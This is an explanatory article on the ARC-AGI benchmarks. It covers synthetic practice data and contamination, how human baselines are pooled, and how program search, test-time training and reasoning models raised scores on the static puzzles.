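Dense practice works only if the hidden tasks resemble the practice tasks, and the design of ARC-AGI-2 made that resemblance more likely. The designers divided the evaluation tasks so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between the public, semi-private and private sets. This was a sensible way to make results on the public tasks predict results on the hidden ones, but it also meant that a developer who imitated the public tasks was probably imitating the hidden ones too. Equal difficulty does not guarantee similar rules,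 and the designers gave the hidden sets priority for newly written tasks. Still, all three sets came from one pool of candidates and followed the same design principles.

Developers can draw on existing sources of practice material. Michael Hodel's RE-ARC is a set of programs that generate endless new examples for each of the 400 training tasks in ARC-AGI-1. ARC-GEN, another public generator, covers the same 400 tasks. Both produce new grids for old rules, so on their own they give a model more practice but no new rules. A collection by Kevin Ellis and colleagues goes further by adding 400,000 ARC-like tasks.

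Large amounts of practice material do not guarantee a high score. Vahdati and colleagues report that the winners of the 2025 competition needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes versions of an open model trained on real tasks plus 95,993 synthetic ones, each in two forms. In a small trial with 18 test inputs from public evaluation tasks, the trained versions solved between one and three, and the original model solved two. These systems were small enough to run under competition limits, and a large reasoning model may benefit much more from the same material. Still, the results show that synthetic tasks must be of the right kind and that a model must be able to learn something general from them.

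A high score on the private set rules out a leak through a company's API, but not dense practice on similar tasks. In December 2026, four teams scored above 85% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, according to Faisal. Yi-Chia Chen had the best result, 91.25%, and EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that it came from an offline test on hidden tasks. Because the test was offline, no company could have learned these tasks from its request logs, but every team could study the public tasks and generate as many imitations as it liked.

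### The colour code in Gemini 3's reasoning

The foundation believes that dense practice has already affected its results. Chollet and colleagues call this "knowledge-dependent overfitting". They argue that reasoning models can adapt to new tasks, but mainly in domains their training covered thoroughly. If the public and hidden tasks are very similar and the training data contains a lot of public ARC material, a model can do well on the hidden tasks without being equally good at unfamiliar problems elsewhere.

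Their main evidence is a passage that Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote while solving a hidden task. Although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid". In ARC's standard display, 3 is green and 6 is magenta.

This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Even if the model had known ARC's ten colours and assigned them to digits at random, the chance of getting both right would have been 1 in 90. Getting both right is therefore good evidence that it learned the code during training and recognised the format from the arrangement of digits.

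The passage makes dense practice more plausible, since a model that has learned the colour code has probably encountered many ARC tasks, but it doesn't show how many or how much they helped. Nor is it evidence that the model had learned any hidden answers, because the code is public and a model could have picked it up from web pages about ARC, other people's software or the public tasks. The code also doesn't help much with solving a puzzle, because the rule would be the same if 3 stood for purple.

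ARC Prize (2025) says it cannot tell whether the overfitting was incidental or intentional and does not know how much difference it made. To measure the effect, researchers would have to train the same model with and without ARC-like material and compare the results, which only the companies that build these models can do. Vahdati and colleagues likewise cannot determine whether larger models' higher scores come from better reasoning, contamination or tuning for the test.

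The word "overfitting" is also slightly misleading here. An overfitted model usually does badly on new examples, but these models do well on hidden tasks. The foundation argues that the hidden tasks are too similar to the public ones to reveal the weakness. It also accepts that the models have some fluid intelligence, so it attributes only part of their scores to practice.

### What was wrong with the first private set

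ARC-AGI-1 had problems long before reasoning models arrived. The organisers used the same private set of only 100 tasks in all four competitions between 2020 and 2024. *ARC AGI 2* estimates that entrants received about 10,000 scores for their attempts during those competitions.

A team learns very little from a single score, but it can learn more by comparing scores. Suppose a team adds a routine for completing symmetrical patterns, and its score rises from 30 to 32. The team has reason to think that the hidden set contains two tasks of this kind, and it can work on improving the routine. Over thousands of attempts, the entrants as a group can adapt their systems to 100 tasks that none of them has seen. Even a team that does not reason this way will tend to keep the changes that raise its score and drop the others, which has much the same effect.

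The second weakness was that brute-force search could solve some tasks without any memorisation. The best entry in 2020 solved 20% of the private tasks by searching through candidate rules. When the organisers later combined the results of all the entries, they found that 49% of the tasks had been solved by at least one team. This count is generous, since a task was included if any one of the 913 teams solved it. But most of the successful entries used some form of brute-force search, which suggests that nearly half of the hidden tasks could be solved with computing power and little of the efficient learning that the test was supposed to measure. Keeping the tasks secret could not prevent this, because a search program does not need to have seen a task before.

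The organisers also found that the public evaluation tasks were generally easier than the private ones, so a system could score lower on the private set even if it had not overfitted.

Besides tasks that resist search, ARC-AGI-2 had larger hidden sets, and its sets were more closely matched in difficulty. Chollet and colleagues announced that from 2025 the live leaderboard would use the semi-private tasks, and the organisers would score entries on the private tasks only once, after the competition closed. Teams also had to publish their code before they received their official private scores. These rules largely stopped teams from using repeated scoring to fit their entries to the private tasks, but developers could still generate practice tasks.

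### Making the hidden tasks unlike the public ones

In 2026, the foundation stopped trying to match the public and hidden sets. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that hidden tasks must now be "out-of-distribution", meaning drawn from a different range of problems than the public examples. The 25 public games show how the screen and controls work, and the designers intended them to be easier and more fun. The 110 hidden games use a wider variety of mechanics, with little overlap. A developer who generates a million variations on the public games will therefore cover only a small part of what the hidden games require. In ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, the public tasks outnumbered those in the private set by about nine to one.

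The drawback is that public scores are now much harder to interpret. In April 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* described the hidden games as significantly more difficult than the public ones, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones, which fits the April description. For open-source systems that it verifies, ARC Prize accepts a difference of up to 15 percentage points between the two sets, compared with three for ARC-AGI-2. Because it is so unclear which set is harder, the gap between scores on the two sets is a poor way to detect a leak.

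The change also does not stop a company from inventing large numbers of games that resemble the test and training a model on them. *ARC-AGI-3* identifies this risk as a form of "domain-specific overfitting". The foundation says it will discount gains from such training as far as possible. It can control the harness, but it cannot inspect a company's training data. As one safeguard, it tests commercial models only if their API earns more than $10 million a month, reasoning that paying customers push companies towards generally useful models. This gives some protection against a model built only to pass ARC, but a company with many customers may still want a high score on a famous test.

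Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, the highest result at the time, but it is hard to tell whether training on similar games contributed. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public, so the company could have trained it on such games, though nobody has shown that it did. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private test of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 was statistically level with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. This would be expected if some of its gain were specific to ARC-AGI-3, but the two tests may also reward different skills. Two months after Opus 5's ARC-AGI-3 score, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on the semi-private games, and ARC Prize published no details of that model's training data with the result.

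A more basic objection is that a task's novelty depends on what the solver has encountered before. People can solve ARC puzzles only because they already have the relevant concepts, so a task with nothing familiar in it would be impossible for them as well. Every usable task therefore combines familiar elements, and the combination can be more or less new. The foundation can measure how much a hidden game differs from its public games, and its designers try to avoid similarities with existing video games, but it cannot measure how much the game differs from a company's unpublished training data. The same game could be quite new to one model and routine for another, and a later model may have had more relevant practice than an earlier one, even if the game has never leaked.

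Novelty still offers some defence, because the less a task resembles the training data, the more the model has to work out for itself, even if nobody can measure the resemblance. The best time to test this is when a new format first appears, before developers have had much time to prepare for it. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. It had scored 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2, the static puzzles, which had been public for years. Some of the drop may reflect a lack of practice, but the games also required exploration and a long memory, and the harness made remembering difficult.

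## What people score and what "easy for humans" means

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best models scored below 1%, and *ARC-AGI-3* contrasted this with 100% for humans. But a model's score is its average over all the games, while the human figure means that at least two testers finished each game. The 100% that ARC Prize gives for people on ARC-AGI-2 has a similar meaning. A typical person scores well below 100% on all three versions.

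### Pooled and typical scores

Suppose ten people try the same ten tasks, and each of them solves six. An x marks a solved task:

```
task         1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9  10
person 1     x  x  x  x  x  x  .  .  .  .
person 2     .  x  x  x  x  x  x  .  .  .
person 3     .  .  x  x  x  x  x  x  .  .
person 4     .  .  .  x  x  x  x  x  x  .
person 5     .  .  .  .  x  x  x  x  x  x
person 6     x  .  .  .  .  x  x  x  x  x
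person 7     x  x  .  .  .  .  x  x  x  x
person 8     x  x  x  .  .  .  .  x  x  x
person 9     x  x  x  x  .  .  .  .  x  x
person 10    x  x  x  x  x  .  .  .  .  x
```

Suppose ten people take a test of ten tasks, with each person solving six tasks and each task solved by six people. Everyone scores 60%, but humans can solve 100% of the test by ARC Prize's standard, which requires only two people to solve each task. If exactly two people solved each task, the average score would be 20%.

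The two-solver rule also lets in some tasks that most people cannot do. If only one person in ten can solve a task, a random group of ten testers still has about a 26% chance of including at least two who can. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* raises this problem and points out that more than 300 candidate tasks for ARC-AGI-2 did not have two solvers. The organisers left such tasks out of the test, so its 100% figure results from how they chose the tasks.

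The pooled figure is still useful because a task nobody can solve may contain a mistake or have no clear rule. But it is a poor standard for judging a single model, which cannot combine its answers with those of nine others.

Chollet and colleagues report that two people scored 97% and 98% on the first private set of ARC-AGI-1 and together solved every task. Two people are too few to represent the public. ARC-AGI-2 is harder for people than ARC-AGI-1, even though ARC Prize's leaderboard gave humans 100% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98% on ARC-AGI-1. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds to solve one from ARC-AGI-2.

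### Scores on ARC-AGI-1

The broadest evidence on the first version comes from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), which covered all 800 public tasks with 1,729 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Most participants received five tasks at random, so ten to twelve people on average tried each one. Participants had three attempts per task, as the original rules allowed, and earned $10 plus a possible $1 bonus.

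| | Training tasks | Evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average after one attempt | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Average after two attempts | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Average after three attempts | 76.2% | 64.2% |
| Tasks that at least one person solved | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Models now get two attempts, so the fairest human figure to compare them with on the evaluation tasks is 60.2%. Other sources often give a higher number. For example, Vahdati and colleagues cite this study for an average of 77% on the evaluation tasks, but 77.2% is the study's optimistic estimate for the easier training tasks.

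Individual scores varied widely. On the evaluation tasks, about a third of participants solved everything they tried, and one in six solved nothing. About a quarter dropped out before finishing. The average after three attempts would have been 55.9% if they had failed all their remaining tasks, and 68.9% if they had solved them all. LeGris and colleagues stress that their averages describe online workers paid at a particular rate and could change with different incentives.

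Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, gave each person many more tasks. They chose 75 from the public training set and allowed three attempts at each. In the first experiment, 40 people recruited through a university job board worked under supervision on a video call and solved 89.5% of the tasks on average. In the second, 220 Mechanical Turk workers solved an average of 80.1% of the tasks they completed, with individual scores from 13.7% to 100%. The researchers excluded anyone who solved ten tasks or fewer, which probably raised the second average a little. Supervision may explain part of the gap, but the groups may also have differed in ability.

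### Scores on ARC-AGI-2

The foundation ran its own study for the second version. *ARC AGI 2* reports that 407 people came to a conference room for 90-minute sessions, some more than once. They received $115 to $150 per session and another $5 for each task they solved. They tried 1,848 test inputs, including many that the designers later dropped, and 62% of their 13,405 attempts succeeded.

The paper also reports that, on average, people solved 66% of the test inputs they attempted in the final tasks, or 75% when the results are grouped by task. Both averages appear to include the public training set, where the designers put tasks that most testers found easy, so neither measures how well people do on the hidden tasks used to score models.

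*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* separately estimates the human success rate on the semi-private tasks. It calculates from a chart in the foundation's paper that an average of about 4.8 people solved each task. ARC Prize had said that nine or ten people attempted each task on average, which implies a success rate of roughly 50%. The estimate is rough, since *ARC AGI 2* says that the number of people who tried a task varied from two to ten. Still, it suggests that a model scoring 60% on these tasks was already doing better than the average tester, even though the leaderboard put humans at 100%.

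The payment scheme may have lowered the human scores. People had a fixed amount of time and earned $5 for each task they solved, so they could make more money by skipping hard tasks. Any task a person viewed for more than five seconds counted as an attempt, so many quick skips would have counted as failures.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the meaning of "human level"

For the third version, the foundation tested people several times a week at a centre in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants. The participants were members of the public, and François Chollet wrote in an online comment that a large fraction were unemployed or under-employed. Each received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game completed.

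The testers received no instructions beyond the available controls. They played each game only once, though they could restart a level. Staff prompted them to finish after 20 minutes, and the attempt ended after 30. About ten people tried each game, and it qualified for the benchmark if at least two of them completed every level. Games that missed this target went back to their developers for more work.

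ARC Prize's published results for the 25 public games add up to 145 completed plays out of 342, or 42%. All ten people who played the game r11l completed it, but only two of 14 completed bp35. In 16 of the 25 games, at least five people reached the end.

As with ARC-AGI-2, these figures depend partly on what the organisers counted. They left out plays of 30 moves or fewer and sessions in which people rushed through games with little effort. Both exclusions probably raised the completion rate. But the median unsuccessful attempt lasted only 5.9 minutes, so many players seem to have stopped long before the time limit, and some might have succeeded if they had kept trying.

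The pooled and typical results for the three versions compare as follows:

| Material | Typical result | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation tasks | 60.2% of tasks solved within two attempts | At least one person solved 98.8% within three attempts |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private tasks | Roughly 50% solved, by an outside estimate | At least two people solved each task |
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | 42% of plays completed the game | At least two people completed each game |

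A model's official ARC-AGI-3 score depends on whether it completes each level and how many moves it takes. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it. Suppose ten people play a level and five complete it, in 20, 30, 40, 60 and 90 moves. The baseline is 40, because the five who failed don't count toward it. Under this scoring, the player who took 60 moves would lose much of the score for that level, and the five who failed would get zero.

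To score 100%, a player has to complete every level of every game about as efficiently as the median successful person. Few people, if any, could do this. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI published the estimate while defending its own models' low scores and did not show the calculation. But 48% is plausible, since people completed 42% of the public games and also earned credit for levels in games they did not finish.

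"Human level" can therefore mean 48%, the average tester's score, or 100%, the score for matching the median successful player on every level. With OpenAI's preferred settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, about ten points below the average tester and more than 60 below a perfect score. The models that scored under 1% at launch were far behind people by either standard.

ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra, with the Provider Adapter harness and its maximum reasoning setting, used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline is the median successful player, a much harder standard than the average tester, so the distinction between the two no longer matters much for this model.

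### How people go wrong

People's mistakes on the static puzzles often follow a rule. Ahn and colleagues found that many participants gave the same wrong answer to a task. In one task, which required adding a red segment to complete a rotating pattern, 54 people were right on their first attempt and 71 submitted one of three common wrong grids. Most of those 71 had probably settled on a plausible rule and applied it carefully, like a solver that keeps the leftmost shape instead of the largest. But the researchers note that some of these rules did not fully fit the demonstrations, so people sometimes failed to check their rule against the examples.

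LeGris and colleagues compared people's errors with those of two systems from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple prompt and Ryan Greenblatt's system, which used GPT-4o to write thousands of candidate programs. On the evaluation tasks, more than a quarter of people's wrong answers had the wrong dimensions, compared with about a tenth or less for the two systems. People were also more likely to submit a copy of a grid shown in the task, which accounted for 9.2% of their errors. Some people may have done this as a way of giving up.

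When the grid size was right, people and machines both got about 19% of cells wrong on average. But people's wrong answers differed from the machines' by about 25%, so they were making different mistakes. The systems tested were much weaker than current models, whose errors may look different.

A second attempt also helped people more than it helped the GPT-4o system. People's success rate on the evaluation tasks rose from 47.8% to 60.2%, and the system's from 38.5% to 42.0%. LeGris and colleagues take this as evidence that people are better at correcting themselves. The comparison is not quite fair, because the GPT-4o system chose its answers by a vote among its programs and did not use the feedback that its first answer was wrong.

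For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), Liu, Warrier and colleagues asked people to think aloud while playing the public ARC-AGI-3 games. They analysed 144 completed games by 64 people and compared them with 119 successful runs by language models using specialised harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the labelling, and the researchers checked samples of the labels.

| Event | People: total (later corrected) | Models: total (later corrected) |
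|---|---|---|
| Accepting a false belief about how the game works | 15 (11) | 593 (451) |
| Failing to reach an intended goal | 1,002 (916) | 822 (728) |
| Making a move by mistake | 136 (134) | 7 (6) |

The first row probably makes people look far more careful than they were. The models wrote down their beliefs in notes and code, where false ones are easy to find, while people did not say everything they were thinking. In 79 cases, people said they did not understand a rule and offered no explanation, compared with 29 cases for the models.

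People also acted more often just to see what would happen, with no particular idea to test. Such attempts made up 40.6% of the actions people took to learn about a game, compared with 10.7% for the models. After first triggering a game mechanism, people took an average of 90.8 moves to recognise how it worked, while the models took 24.4. The study covers only successful games, so it cannot show why people fail to finish.

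There is less evidence about children. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and colleagues (2024) gave children, adults and language models a simplified set of ARC puzzles in *Do large language models solve ARC visual analogies like people do?* Children and adults did better than most of the models. When young children and models could not find the answer, they often copied part of the puzzle. Other human errors tended to show a partial grasp of the concept, while the models' other errors were more likely to be simple combinations of the given grids.

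These puzzles were much smaller than most ARC tasks. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025) describes the set as 17 tasks with one demonstration each, on grids of 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 cells. The results show that children can solve puzzles of this kind, but not that they could manage the full test. This evidence gives only limited support to the idea that ARC depends on knowledge people acquire very early.

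### Do ARC scores match other intelligence tests?

Chollet presented ARC as a possible intelligence test for people as well as machines. Researchers could check whether it measures fluid intelligence in people by giving a few hundred participants ARC, Raven's Progressive Matrices and a vocabulary test. If it does, people who do well on Raven's should also tend to do well on ARC, and the link between vocabulary and ARC scores should be weaker.

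There is very little evidence of this kind. None of the large studies described above reports its participants' scores on an established intelligence test. *ARC AGI 2* states that people at the higher end of the intelligence distribution could solve more than 97% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks. But the only results it gives that match this figure are those of the two original testers, and it reports no separate measure of their intelligence.

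ARC might instead measure mainly visuospatial ability, the skill of picturing shapes and working out how they fit together or move. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) says it would not be surprising if future research linked the two, and argues that ARC leaves out the large class of reasoning that depends on language. Raven's also uses shapes, so visuospatial ability could explain a correlation between the two tests. To check, researchers would need to measure that ability separately and see whether, among people with similar levels of it, those who score higher on Raven's still tend to score higher on ARC.

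Some indirect evidence supports Chollet's interpretation. In Ahn and colleagues' second experiment, tasks with more complex rules were harder for people (a correlation of 0.61), while grid size and the number of colours made almost no difference. This suggests that people struggle mainly to find the rule, although a complex rule may also require more visuospatial skill.

Chollet also predicted that practice on ARC tasks would not improve people's scores on new ones. In the same experiment, participants started their answers sooner as the session went on but became slightly less accurate. This fits the view that fluid intelligence is hard to train, though fatigue over two hours could have hidden a benefit from practice.

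The ARC-AGI-2 study found no clear relationship between performance and people's occupation, technical experience or self-reported skill in mathematics, programming and puzzles. The foundation concludes that the tasks measure general problem-solving rather than specialised knowledge. But people who do well on intelligence tests are more likely to enter technical professions, so a good test of fluid intelligence might be expected to show some relationship with occupation. The result is reasonable evidence that ARC does not require professional training, but it gives little evidence about whether the test measures fluid intelligence.

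## How language models came to solve the static puzzles

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, solved none of the tasks in ARC-AGI-1, and GPT-4o, released four years later, solved 5%. Models had become far larger in that time, but developers were still giving the model a puzzle and taking the first grid it wrote. Scores began to climb when developers found ways to make a system do more computation on each task before it answered.

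### Why immediate answers fail

A language model that answers immediately has to choose the top-left cell before it has written anything about the rule. In the last test input of the worked example, that cell belongs to a green bar, which should turn black because the red rectangle is larger. So the model has to find the shapes, compare their sizes and reject the green one before it writes the first cell. A neural network can do only a limited amount of calculation per token, so this is a lot to do at once.

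Newer models still do badly without reasoning. According to ARC Prize figures cited in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B solves 1.5% of the semi-private tasks in ARC-AGI-2 with reasoning turned off, 22.8% at its low reasoning setting, and 42.4% at a much higher setting, which costs $0.45 per task. The weights are the same in each case, so the difference comes from the text the model writes before it answers.

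The researchers also trained Qwen to answer directly, using 37,201 puzzles with correct answers but no reasoning. It scored only 2.08% on the semi-private tasks. They then trained it further on 1,147 official puzzles and gave it nine test inputs from five of those puzzles, and it got all nine wrong. The sample is tiny, and this kind of training changes only a small set of added parameters, but the result suggests that a model cannot necessarily reproduce an ARC answer just because it appeared in its training data.

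### Writing the rule as a program

There are two main ways to answer an ARC task. In transduction, the system produces the output grid directly. In induction, it writes the rule as a program and then runs the program on the test input. For the invented task in which only the largest shape survives, the program might look like this:

```
def transform(grid):
    shapes = find_shapes(grid)        # touching cells of one colour
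    largest = max(shapes, key=len)    # the shape with the most cells
    return draw(largest, size(grid))  # copy it to an empty grid
```

Programs have the advantage that a computer can check them against the demonstration pairs. A program that gives the wrong output for any pair is wrong, and one that gets them all right may be the intended rule. A grid that the model produces directly cannot be checked this way, because the solver does not have the correct output to compare it with.

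In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used this check to get far better results from GPT-4o. His system handled each task in five steps:

1. GPT-4o received the grids as text and as images, together with examples of how to work out a rule and turn it into code.
2. It wrote about 5,000 Python programs.
3. The system ran every program on the demonstration inputs and compared the results with the correct outputs.
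4. GPT-4o received the most promising failures, along with the mistakes they had made, and wrote about 3,000 revised programs.
5. The programs that fitted all the demonstrations voted on the test output, and the system submitted the most popular grids.

The system scored 43% on the semi-private tasks, compared with 5% for GPT-4o alone. Generating many programs could produce such a large gain even if each program was unlikely to be right. Suppose each program is an independent attempt with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The chance that at least one of 5,000 programs is right is then 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99%, and the demonstrations help the system identify a correct one. But if each program has only a one in a million chance, 5,000 attempts have only a 0.5% chance of success. Greenblatt found that doubling the number of programs added only about three percentage points, so for many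 tasks GPT-4o's chance of writing a correct program was evidently too small for more attempts to help much.

A program can also fit every demonstration and still be wrong. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* measured how often this happens with Qwen3.8-27B on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2. After each of 344 attempts, the researchers had the model write its rule as a Python function. Of these programs, 98 reproduced all the demonstrations, and 76 of those also gave the correct test output. The other 22 got the test output wrong despite passing every available check. Some may have used a shortcut like "keep the leftmost shape", and others may have had a coding error that affected only the test input.

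Even so, using the program's output as a second answer raised the score from 38.47%, for the model's first attempts alone, to 48.47%. Part of the gain comes from avoiding copying errors, since a model can infer a rule correctly and still miswrite one cell of a large grid.

### Which tasks suit which method

Li and colleagues trained one model to write programs (induction) and another to produce grids (transduction), using the same architecture and training problems (cited in Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*). The two models solved overlapping but different sets of tasks. The program-writing model did better on tasks that needed exact calculation or a combination of several concepts, while the grid model did better on fuzzier, perceptual tasks.

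This makes sense given what each method requires. A program can count the cells in a shape of any size without error. Code for a rule such as "remove the noise" is much harder to write, because it has to specify exactly which cells count as noise. The grid model doesn't need an explicit definition, but it has to get every cell right without a program to do the counting.

Nishat and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments with small language models. When the models wrote a rule as a program, they produced some correct solutions that they did not produce when writing grids directly. Accuracy also fell sharply on material unlike the training data, even when the rule stayed the same and only the size of the grids changed. A person who understands "keep the largest shape" can easily apply it to a bigger grid, so this failure suggests that the small models had learned something narrower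 than the rule.

Writing programs was not enough for small models to do well on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test. SOAR, a system by Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer that trains a language model on its own attempts to find programs, reached 52% on ARC-AGI-1. In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis describes a three-month project with Lewis Hemens to extend this approach to ARC-AGI-2. Their system solved 1.67% of the semi-private tasks.

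### Adjusting the model on each task

The best systems in the 2024 competition used test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on the demonstration pairs of a task before the model answers it. The difficulty is that a typical task has only three pairs, and a neural network usually needs far more examples. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues dealt with this by turning each task into many practice puzzles:

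1. The system hides the output of one demonstration and treats that pair as a test, with the other pairs as its demonstrations. Three pairs give three practice puzzles.
2. It rotates and reflects the grids. There are eight possible orientations, so three puzzles become 24.
3. It swaps colours in the same way throughout a puzzle, which produces many more.
4. It trains the model briefly on these puzzles, making the correct outputs more probable.
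5. The adjusted model answers the real test input, and the system returns to the original weights for the next task.

The reflections may also keep the model from learning some shortcuts. In the worked example, the largest shape in every demonstration is also the leftmost, but in a mirror image it is the rightmost. "Keep the largest" works for both versions, while a rule based on position would have to change between them. Training on both may therefore make the model more likely to learn the size rule, but it doesn't prevent shortcuts that work equally well in every orientation.

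A German team called the ARChitects won the 2024 competition with 53.5% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Another team, MindsAI, scored 55.5% but did not publish its code, so it could not win a prize. The ARChitects trained a language model to write grids as text, then trained it again on each hidden task. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* explains that their system collected every candidate grid above a probability threshold, then tested how likely each one was when the puzzle was rotated or reflected.

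For example, suppose the model gives grid A a probability of 0.6 in the original orientation but 0.01 in a mirror image, and gives grid B a probability of 0.3 in both. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.006 for A and 0.09 for B, so the system ranks B higher. It multiplies them because a model that has found the rule should reach the same answer however the puzzle is turned or mirrored.

Test-time training fits Chollet's idea of intelligence better than sampling thousands of programs does, because the system learns from a few examples. But these models also trained extensively before the test. NVARC, the winning system of 2025, trained on 3.26 million examples, many of them variations on the same puzzles, before adapting to any hidden task. The released version has only 4 billion parameters and writes its answers without a chain of reasoning, yet it scores about 29% on the semi-private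 tasks of ARC-AGI-2, far above the 1.5% that Qwen3.8-27B scores with its reasoning off. Test-time training probably accounts for part of the difference, and the millions of practice examples may also contribute.

NVIDIA researchers Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget built NVARC. ARC Prize (2025) lists its official result as 24.03% on the private tasks, at $0.20 per task. Among 1,455 teams, the ARChitects came second with 16.53% and MindsAI third with 12.64%. All three were well short of the 85% needed for the grand prize.

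For their 2025 entry, the ARChitects replaced their original model with a masked diffusion model. It starts with the whole output grid hidden, predicts values for the cells and can then revise them, whereas an ordinary language model has to write the cells in order from the top left. They also gave the model two-dimensional positions, so that a cell's vertical neighbours are as close to it as its horizontal ones. An ordinary language model receives the grid as a single line of text, in which vertical neighbours are far apart. However, the new system needed the size of the output grid in advance.

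### Reasoning models and the o3 result

Companies train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems with answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The model can then use the same kinds of reasoning on a new puzzle. It proposes a rule in words, compares it with the demonstrations, and tries another if they don't match. ARC Prize quotes a passage in which QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model, suggests that the rule might repeat each input row three times and then checks this against the third row of the output.

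This is induction in a loose sense, since the model states a rule before applying it, but it usually does not write code. None of Qwen3.8-27B's 344 attempts contained Python until the researchers asked for it. The model applies the rule itself, so it can make mistakes that a program would not.

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, scored 18% on ARC-AGI-1 in September 2024, less than half the score of Greenblatt's system. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks, and 87.5% when it used much more computing power.

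| | Lower-compute o3 | Higher-compute o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Score on 100 semi-private tasks | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Attempts generated per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Total tokens | 33 million | 5.7 billion |
| Cost per task, first estimate | About $20 | About $3,400 |
| Cost per task, later estimate | About $200 | About $30,000 |

The higher-compute version used its extra computing power to make more attempts at each task, 1,024 instead of six, with about the same amount of reasoning in each. Over 100 tasks, the lower-compute version used 33 million tokens, or 55,000 per attempt, and the higher-compute version used 5.7 billion, or about 55,700 per attempt. Making about 170 times as many attempts raised the score by 11.8 percentage points.

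The costs are uncertain because o3 was not yet on sale. ARC Prize raised its estimates about tenfold in 2025, when it based them on the prices of o1-pro, another OpenAI model. Under either estimate, the higher-compute version was extremely expensive for a task that takes a person about half a minute.

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training tasks, or about 300 puzzles. The rules allow this, but ARC Prize had no version of o3 without the ARC training for comparison, so it could not tell how much the training had helped.

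OpenAI said that the version of o3 it released in April 2025 had no ARC tasks in its training data. It scored 53% at its medium reasoning setting, more than 20 percentage points below the lower-compute preview. But the released version was a different model and used less computing power, so the lack of ARC training may explain only part of the drop. Even 53% was about ten times GPT-4o's score, and most of that gain must have come from something other than ARC-specific training.

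*PotARCin* (2026), a paper on how robustly models learn ARC rules, credits reasoning models with raising scores on ARC-AGI-1 close to the maximum. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the benchmark's semi-private tasks.

### The drop on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 appeared on 24 March 2025, three months after o3's result, and scores fell almost to zero again. On its leaderboard, ARC Prize estimates from partial testing that the lower-compute o3 preview would score about 4%, at $200 per task. The released o3 scored about 3%, and models without extended reasoning scored around zero.

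The new tasks used the same format of coloured grids, so unfamiliarity with it cannot explain the drop. The rules were harder for people as well as machines, but people's scores fell much less. The drop is therefore good evidence that o3's performance on ARC-AGI-1 depended on the tasks being fairly simple, but it does not show that the model had merely memorised them.

Reasoning models soon began to score higher on the new tasks. xAI's Grok 4 reached about 16% in July 2025. By early December, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 per task, the highest score ARC Prize had yet verified for a commercial model without additional software.

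### Refinement loops

The highest verified score in early December 2025 came from a refinement loop, which proposes a solution, then repeatedly checks it against the demonstration pairs and revises it. Chollet and colleagues call such loops the defining theme of that year. The final steps of Greenblatt's system were an early version of this, but he relied mainly on producing many independent programs. A refinement loop relies more on improving the promising ones.

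Jeremy Berman's system searches for solutions through a kind of evolution. A language model writes a set of candidate solutions, the system tests each on the demonstrations, and the model revises the best ones using information about their mistakes. This repeats until a candidate reproduces all the demonstrations or the system runs out of attempts. The first version evolved Python programs. The 2025 version evolved instructions in plain English, which a language model then carried out, so the system could use rules that are easy to describe but awkward to code.

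Eric Pang kept to Python and added a library of programs. When the system finds a useful program for one task, it stores the program so the model can reuse it on later tasks. ARC tasks have different rules, but many require the same operations, such as separating a grid into shapes. With a library, the system does not have to work these out each time.

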